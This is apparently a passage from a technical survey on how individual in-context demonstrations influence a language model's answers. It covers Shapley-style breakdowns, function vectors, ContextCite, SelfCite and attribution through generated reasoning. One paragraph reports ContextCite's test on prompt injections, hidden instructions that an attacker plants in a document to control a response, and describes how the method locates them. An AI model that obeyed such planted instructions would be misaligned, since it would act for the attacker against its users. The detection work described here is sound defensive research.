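where the first number refers to routing and the second to content. This is a Shapley value with two players. If the four accuracies were F(0,0) = 40%, F(1,0) = 70%, F(0,1) = 50% and F(1,1) = 80%, routing would get 30 points of the 40-point gain and content would get 10.

On ambiguous prompts, routing contributed at least five points in 146 of 180 combinations of model, task and prompt design, and content did so in 56. In only three combinations, content contributed that much but routing did not. On ordinary prompts, neither contributed that much in 48 of 90 combinations. Contextualization thus improves the task vector mainly by directing attention to the more informative demonstrations, and it matters most when some demonstrations are uninformative.

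The last token's query vector also depends on the demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues replaced this vector with one from a prompt with unrelated demonstrations, attention in most ambiguous tasks moved from the clear demonstrations to the ambiguous ones. Changing only the query's text mainly reduced the total attention to the demonstrations. Capitalization was again an exception, because the query's text had more influence on which demonstrations the model attended to most.

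One of Bakalova and colleagues' results looks inconsistent with this. Accuracy barely changed when they replaced the keys or the query vectors on the links to the last token with those from other prompts for the same task. But every demonstration in those prompts was clear, so it hardly mattered which ones got the most attention. Taking the replacements from the same task may also have limited the effect. Routing can still be decisive in a prompt full of ambiguous verbs like "put".

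### Looking up a similar demonstration

In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho and colleagues describe a lookup process that is closer to an induction head. The model retrieves the labels of inputs that resemble the query, so a demonstration's contribution depends heavily on the query.

The two accounts probably differ because they are based on different tasks. Cho and colleagues studied sentence classification, where the right answer is usually one of the labels in the prompt, so copying the label of a similar demonstration works well. In the capitals prompt, no demonstration contains "Lima", so the model has to extract the task and apply it to Peru.

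Their own tests suggest that the lookup is only part of the process. With four demonstrations, Llama 3 8B was 68.6% accurate on average over six datasets. Cho and colleagues then cut specific attention links in every layer:

| Link cut | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Demonstration's text → token before its label | −30.6 |
| Query's text → last token | −28.4 |
| Token before the label → label | −3.4 |
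| Label → last token | −10.2 |
| No demonstrations at all | −17.9 |

Cutting the same number of random links usually lowered the score by less than two points, so these particular links matter. But the lookup can't work without the link from the labels to the last token. With that link cut, the model still scored about eight points higher than with no demonstrations, so the information must have reached the last token by other routes.

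Information can travel between demonstrations through the model's label predictions. At the token before the third label, for example, the model has already used the first two demonstrations to predict that label, and later tokens can copy this prediction directly. Cutting the links between these tokens lowered performance by 1.6 points. Cho and colleagues also found that the model represented an input's meaning better when more demonstrations came before it. So even when the model looks up an individual demonstration, what it finds depends partly on the demonstrations before it.

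### Two mechanisms in one architecture

Experiments with small models trained on artificial data suggest that a transformer can learn either kind of process. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer models on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain had its own table of these probabilities, and each pair of neighbouring states in a sequence served as an example drawn from that table.

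When the training data came from many chains, the model developed an induction head. It found earlier occurrences of the current state and averaged what had followed them, which also worked for chains it had never seen. When there were few chains, the model memorised their tables and used the sequence to recognise which one applied:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ)

Here λ turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, φ is the average of these vectors, and ψ combines φ with the current state. When Gibson and colleagues replaced φ with the average from another chain's sequence, the model made predictions for that chain. The boundary was at about 94 chains. With somewhat more chains, models first learned the general method and later drifted into memorisation.

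The recognition mechanism comes about as close as a model could to processing each pair separately, since each pair adds its own term to φ. But the pairs don't affect the answer independently, because ψ is not linear. Once φ clearly identifies a chain, further evidence for that chain changes the answer very little.

These models are far smaller than language models, and their sequences have no separate demonstrations. But they show that we can't tell which account is right from the architecture alone. A language model may well use both mechanisms, in proportions that vary with the task.

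### Effects outside the function vector

Demonstrations also change how the model processes the query itself. Qiu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-R*, a method for reproducing the effect of demonstrations without keeping them in the prompt, derive an exact breakdown for a single attention head. Let A₀ and V₀ be the attention weights and values of the query's tokens without demonstrations, and let ΔA and ΔV be the changes when demonstrations are present. A_D and V_D are the weights and values of the demonstrations' tokens. The head's output changes from A₀V₀ to (A₀ + ΔA)(V₀ + ΔV) + A_D V_D, so the difference is

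ΔA V₀ + A₀ ΔV + ΔA ΔV + A_D V_D

The four terms are the change in routing within the query, the change in the query's content, the interaction of these two changes, and the information read directly from the demonstrations. For example, suppose the query is a single token with a value of 4, which gets all the attention when there are no demonstrations. With demonstrations, its value rises to 5 and its attention weight falls to 0.6, while the demonstrations have a value of 10 and a weight of 0.4. The output rises from 4 to 7, and the four terms are −1.6, 1, −0.4 and 4 respectively, which add up to the increase of 3.

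Only the last term is a sum over the demonstrations' tokens, so it alone divides naturally among the demonstrations. The first three depend on the demonstrations as a group. The breakdown follows from algebra and holds for any attention head, trained or not, so it doesn't show how large each term is in practice. Qiu and colleagues developed it for models that process both images and text.

Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, tested how much of the effect a single fixed vector can capture. Their method is called Attention-Patching, although it differs from activation patching. They recorded how a set of demonstrations changed the output of each attention layer and fitted a permanent change to the model's weights that imitated it. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the average accuracies on 12 classification tasks were:

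| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 73.5% |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 78.6% |
| Function vector | 73.5% |
| Same shift for every token, in each layer | 72.8% |
| Shift that depends on the current token's representation | 80.6% |

A fixed shift did not help on average, but one that varied with the input did slightly better than the demonstrations. The effect of a set of demonstrations therefore depends on the query and the token the model is processing. The function vector did better in Gemma-2 27B, raising accuracy from 82.2% to 85.0%, but demonstrations raised it to 87.9%. An additive account of the function vector may therefore miss much of what demonstrations do in classification, even if it is accurate for short word tasks.

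These results also bear on whether demonstrations act as training data. Dherin and colleagues found that a single fixed weight change could largely replace the context in a small regression model. Woo and colleagues achieved something similar in a language model, and their change worked for new queries from the same benchmarks. This doesn't show that it would work for dissimilar queries.

### Additive contributions can still depend on one another

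A weighted sum looks like a ready-made set of scores, with each demonstration credited for its own term. But the terms don't give the effect of deletion, because attention weights have to sum to one. Suppose three demonstrations contribute vectors a, b and c with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and ignore the attention to other tokens. If we delete the first and nothing else changes, softmax rescales the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The function vector then changes by

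(0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c) − (0.6b + 0.4c) = 0.5 × [a − (0.6b + 0.4c)]

So the effect of deleting *a* depends on how much *a* differs from the average of the others. If *a* equals that average, deleting it changes nothing, even though it supplied half of the vector.

In a real model, removing the first demonstration changes other things too. Under contextualization, b and c might be different vectors without it, and the model might divide its attention between them differently. The later layers also convert the function vector into an answer, and that step need not be linear. Wang and colleagues' close fit is compatible with all of this, since it describes how the contributions combine in one prompt, not what they would be in another.

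Unequal weights can also let a minority of demonstrations determine the answer. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested four models on tasks that they could not do without demonstrations, such as working out which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for. Changing a single demonstration to follow a different rule lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst case. Accuracy still fell when seven of the eight demonstrations were correct. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the wrong answer followed the minority rule 81% of the time.

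The size of the drop depended on the altered demonstration's position. Jiao and colleagues traced this partly to attention heads in the early and middle layers that attend too much to certain positions. They found signs of both rules in those layers, but the model became confident in an answer only in the late layers. Switching off a small number of these heads improved performance by over 10%. Treating all demonstrations as equally influential would therefore be a poor model of this process, as would any score that gave a demonstration the same credit in every position.

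The evidence for contextualization comes mostly from open models with at most 27 billion weights and from tasks that map one word or short phrase to another. Bakalova and colleagues used a single model family and chose tasks that Gemma-2 2B does well. The figures are therefore a poor guide to today's much larger models, or to prompts whose demonstrations are whole paragraphs. The finding that separate processing can fail is more likely to generalise, because the full model had enough information in every case and failed only when the links between demonstrations were cut.

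Anyone with access to a model's weights can mask attention between the demonstrations in a prompt and measure how much the answer's probability changes. If it barely changes, scoring the demonstrations separately is reasonable for that prompt. A large change is harder to interpret, because the model may rely on information passing between demonstrations, or it may just perform badly with a mask it wasn't trained with.

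## Do the explanations still hold when the answer is many tokens long?

Most of the experiments so far involve one-word answers, such as a label or a capital city. In a longer answer, a demonstration can affect a later token directly, through the model's attention to it, or indirectly, through its effect on the tokens the model wrote earlier in the answer.

### A two-token answer

Suppose the answer is "Lima", which the tokenizer splits into the tokens "Li" and "ma". One demonstration raises the probability of "Li" from 0.5 to 0.9. Once the model has written "Li", it gives "ma" a probability of 0.9 with or without the demonstration.

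| | Without the demonstration | With it | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Li" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.588 |
| "ma", given "Li" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| "Lima" | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.588 |

The whole effect of 0.588 nats falls on the first token, but the second token may also depend on the demonstration. Suppose "ma" has a probability of only 0.1 after any first token other than "Li". The demonstration then raises the overall probability that the second token is "ma" from 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The score for "ma" doesn't reflect this rise because it is calculated with "Li" already fixed as the first token.

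This is harmless when explaining the whole answer, but it can mislead when explaining one part of it. *ContextCite* gives the example of a model that reads a person's year of birth in a document and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Removing the year from the document might barely change the probability of the second sentence, because the model can work out the age from the first. The age would then seem to have no source in the document.

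Researchers also have to decide how to combine the tokens' scores. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) averages the log probabilities over the answer and mentions the sum as an alternative. If only the first token's log probability changes in a 100-token answer, and it changes by 0.588 nats, the average changes by only about 0.006 nats. With a sum, many small changes that reflect style can outweigh the change in a decisive word, since 100 changes of 0.01 nats add up to 1 nat.

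### Scoring the old answer or writing a new one

After removing a demonstration, an experimenter can compute the probability of the original answer, or let the model write a new answer and compare it with the original. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) takes the second approach, generating a new output for every altered prompt. *Multi-Level Explanations* allows either.

Scoring the original answer without a demonstration measures how much the demonstration supported that exact text, while generating a new answer shows what the model would have written without it. The two can disagree in either direction. Suppose a model ends its solution to a maths problem with "So the answer is 12", but writes "Result: 12" when the demonstration is removed. The original sentence has become much less probable, but the answer is the same. Now suppose the software always picks the most probable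 token, and removing a demonstration lowers the first token's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 while raising a rival's from 0.49 to 0.51. The original token's log probability falls by only 0.04 nats, but the model starts with a different token and might go on to a different answer.

Generating a new answer is slower than scoring an existing text, because the model has to run once for every token, while a single pass can score the whole text. If the software samples tokens at random, two answers to the same prompt can also differ, so the experimenter needs several answers to the full prompt to measure this variation. The result also depends on how the experimenter measures similarity between answers. A measure based on wording could treat "12" and "13" as nearly the same answer, while one based on the final number would ignore any change in the reasoning.

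### How ContextCite works

*ContextCite* scores the original answer. To explain one statement in a response, it goes through these steps:

1. Divide the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Choose a random subset by keeping each part with a probability of one half, and delete the rest.
3. Run the model on the shortened context and compute the probability p of the original statement, given the query and everything the model wrote before that statement.
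4. Convert p to a logit.
5. After 32 or more such runs, use LASSO to predict the logit from which parts were present. The coefficients are the scores.

The same runs can explain every statement in the response. The number of runs needed grows roughly with k log d, where d is the number of parts and k is the number that matter to the statement. The method therefore needs relatively few runs for documents with hundreds of sentences, but this advantage is smaller for a prompt with only eight demonstrations.

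*ContextCite* describes two main tests. The first deletes the one, three or five highest-scoring parts and measures how far the statement's log probability falls. The second draws new random subsets, adds up the scores of the parts in each, and checks whether these sums rank the subsets in the same order as the statement's actual probability does. On summaries and answers to questions from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat attention weights, gradient norm, similarity of meaning and leave-one-out. But both tests keep the earlier sentences of the response in place, so a method could do well on them and still miss the source of the person's age.

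Another test used prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the response. ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the type of attack. As with Ye and colleagues' decisive demonstration, the correct source is known. But a hidden instruction is probably easier to identify than a demonstration, because nothing else in the document has the same effect, while demonstrations often duplicate one another. The paper describes attribution to demonstrations as a special case of its problem, but its main tests used articles and documents.

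### Training a model to cite its sources

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used the effects of removal to teach a model to cite the sentences behind its own statements. The model writes a list of sentence numbers after each statement r. The reward for a citation adds two quantities:

drop = log p(r | full context) − log p(r | context without the cited sentences)

hold = log p(r | cited sentences only) − log p(r | full context)

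The drop is large if the statement needs the cited sentences, and the hold is high if those sentences are enough by themselves. The full-context terms cancel in the sum, which leaves

reward = log p(r | cited sentences only) − log p(r | context without the cited sentences)

This reward handles duplicates better than leave-one-out does. In the earlier example with duplicates A and B and an uninformative C (probability 0.8 with A or B, 0.2 without either), leave-one-out scores all three zero. The reward is 0 for citing A, −1.39 for citing C and 1.39 for citing A and B together. But it is also 1.39 for citing all three, so the reward has no penalty for useless additions. Chuang and colleagues limited this problem by rejecting citations of more than 384 tokens, unless they came from a single sentence.

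They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could already write citations. For each statement they sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They also trained the model to prefer such citations. The measure was citation F1, which combines how fully the cited text supports each statement with how relevant the citations are:

| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
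| ContextCite, 32 runs | 64.3 |
| ContextCite, 256 runs | 68.9 |
| Starting model | 73.8 |
| Best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| Training on preferred citations | 77.9 |
| Training, then best of ten | 79.1 |

The ContextCite rows come from a different version of Llama, so the comparison isn't exact. Chuang and colleagues also used ContextCite to produce 11,000 training examples for a model with no special training in citation. That model scored 65.7, and 71.5 after the same two improvements.

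These scores come from GPT-4o, which judged whether the cited sentences supported the statement. A sentence can support a statement without having influenced the model, for instance if the model had already learned the fact in training. The results therefore show that removal effects help find supporting text, but are weaker evidence that the citations are faithful. The reward also keeps the earlier statements in the context, so it has the same problem with the person's age.

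### Shortcuts for long contexts

AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores for an existing answer. Only one of its shortcuts depends on the causal mask:

| Shortcut | Assumption | Needs the causal mask? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse stored keys and values | text before the deleted part is unaffected | yes | 2 times faster in theory, about 1.6 in practice |
| Remove groups before single parts | a group's effect is close to the sum of its parts' effects | no | correlation of 0.97 |
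| Score with a smaller model | both models respond to deletions in similar ways | no | correlation of 0.94 for 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for 1 billion, compared with 70 billion |
| Discard parts with a smaller model, then score the rest with the large one | the smaller model keeps the parts that matter | no | about 90% of important parts kept in half the context |

Reusing the cache gives the exact scores, apart from rounding. The other shortcuts are approximations that could work just as well in a prefix model. Using a smaller model is easiest when the answer is fixed, because the smaller model only has to score the text the large model wrote. If the smaller model wrote its own answers, the two models' scores might differ only because the answers did.

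Liu and colleagues tested short answers to questions about long documents. The cache saves less processing when the answer is long, because the answer comes after all the demonstrations and the model has to process it again after each deletion. Suppose a prompt has eight demonstrations of 100 tokens each, and the query and answer together take up 500 tokens. Deleting each demonstration in turn requires processing 9,600 tokens without the cache and 6,800 with it, a reduction of 29%, compared with 50% for the demonstrations alone.

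The mask also lets a single pass score every demonstration's output, as in Kossen and colleagues' tests. In *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) adjusted the starting vectors of a prompt's tokens to make the demonstrations' outputs more probable. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a format-recognition task from 17% to 36%, but made no difference to completing strings or looking up entries. These probabilities may indicate how well the prompt conveys the task. But the query comes after the demonstrations, so the probabilities are the same for every query and can't show which demonstration mattered for a particular answer.

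### Passing credit through earlier text

One way to include indirect effects is to score how much each part of the prompt influences each sentence the model writes, then pass that credit on to later sentences. The method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) does this and works with any existing scoring method. For each generated sentence, it scores all the preceding text, including the model's own, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one.

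Suppose a model writes one sentence of reasoning and then an answer:

| Influence on | Demonstration A | Demonstration B | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Answer, direct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Answer, total | 0.58 | 0.42 | |

A's total is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58, and B's is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, so A has more influence overall even though B has more direct influence. For longer texts, W(I − W)⁻¹ adds up the contributions of every path, where W is the table of direct influences and I is the identity matrix.

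The researchers tested this on school maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, using Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The scores covered the relevant sentences better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. However, this measure is higher when scores are spread evenly over the relevant sentences, and passing credit through several steps may tend to even scores out. Better evidence comes from a deletion test on these problems, in which the researchers deleted the highest-scoring sentences first and the probability of the output fell faster in all 40 comparisons.

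The method makes some strong assumptions. Since the scores can't be negative, no demonstration can count against an answer. Since they always sum to one, the prompt gets full credit even for a fact that came from the model's weights. Multiplying the scores also assumes that whatever influenced a sentence influenced the part of it that mattered later. If demonstration A only affected the wording of the reasoning, it would still get credit for the answer. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction and don't claim it represents the model's internal computation.

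Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, apply a similar idea to conversations in which a model uses external tools. They score the earlier messages for influence. If the model itself wrote an influential message, they trace that message to its own sources. In one example, a model tells an airline customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. A single round of scoring points to a message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. Tracing further back leads to the customer's health reason and a user ID from much earlier. Across four models, tracing raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

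Language models wrote the reference answers for this test, though people checked some of them. The tracing model can also differ from the one that wrote the conversation. The results are therefore good evidence that the method finds where information first appeared, but less direct evidence of how the original model used it. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) makes the same distinction between direct and indirect contributions for models that answer questions about images. None of these three studies tested demonstrations.

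### Demonstrations with written-out reasoning

There is little direct evidence on how a single demonstration affects the answer when the demonstrations include written reasoning. The closest studies either change all the demonstrations together, or use demonstrations without reasoning and ask the model to reason before it answers.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, had models write solutions to maths problems with and without demonstrations (worked solutions) in the prompt. Much of the demonstrations' apparent benefit came from the grading software, which took the last number in the output as the answer and often misread solutions in other formats. After they corrected this, models such as the larger Qwen2.5 ones generally did as well or better without demonstrations. Older or weaker models, including Llama-2-7B, were still more accurate with them.

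Cheng and colleagues also replaced half of the words in the demonstrations with "XXX". In most tests with Qwen2.5 models, this barely reduced accuracy, and the 72-billion-parameter model sometimes did slightly better. So for strong models, the total effect of the demonstrations on accuracy was close to zero, although they did affect the format. A method that scores the original text could still give such demonstrations high scores, since phrases like "So the answer is" may be much less probable without them. Results on individual problems could also have changed even where average accuracy did not, but the study did not trace such changes to single demonstrations.

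*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on nine datasets where the demonstrations were input-output pairs that followed a definite rule and included no reasoning. On average, models were 5.1 percentage points less accurate when they wrote out their reasoning than when they answered directly.

In these experiments, reasoning before answering seems to have lowered accuracy partly because it put distance between the demonstrations and the answer. Accuracy also generally fell when models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down before answering, and it fell further as the recitation got longer. When the researchers moved the model's reasoning in front of the demonstrations, accuracy rose substantially but stayed below that of direct answers.

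The written rule was also often wrong when the answer was right. On MiniSCAN, a dataset of made-up commands to translate, models that wrote out their reasoning got 16.65% of the answers right. Separate tests checked whether the models could find the rule and whether they could apply the correct rule, and they passed both in only 5.32% of cases. More than two thirds of the right answers therefore came on questions where the model had failed at least one of these tests. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations also influence the answer without going through the written reasoning. If so, passing credit through a wrong rule could give a misleading explanation. They tested models from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well be better at finding rules.

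Ye and colleagues' experiment with written reasoning comes closest to a direct test. Token scores for the final answer ranked the decisive demonstration first barely more often than chance, as we would expect if the demonstration mainly influenced the reasoning, which then determined the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* treats attributing a response to the model's own written thoughts as a separate task from attributing it to the context. Explaining a demonstration's effect would require connecting the two attributions.

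*Thought Anchors* (2025) instead regenerates part of the reasoning. It measures a sentence's importance by replacing it with a newly sampled one, letting the model continue, and checking whether the final answers change. The new sentence often means the same as the old one, so the paper counts only replacements with a different meaning. Even then, *Thought Branches* (2025) finds that the removed idea often reappears later in the reasoning. To measure the idea's full effect, it uses only continuations in which the idea never returns. The same problem may arise when an experimenter deletes a demonstration, since the model might still write the step that the demonstration illustrated.

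To separate the direct and indirect effects of a demonstration, an experimenter could sample reasoning with and without it, then measure the probability of the final answer with and without it for each set of reasoning. Suppose the average probabilities were:

| | Demonstration present for the answer | Demonstration absent for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written with it | 0.90 | 0.85 |
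| Reasoning written without it | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Removing the demonstration altogether lowers the probability by 0.40. Removing it only from the answer stage lowers the probability by 0.05, and a method that holds the reasoning fixed would detect only this part. Keeping the demonstration at the answer stage but using reasoning written without it lowers the probability by 0.30. The remaining 0.05 is an interaction effect, because the demonstration matters more for the answer when the reasoning was written without it.
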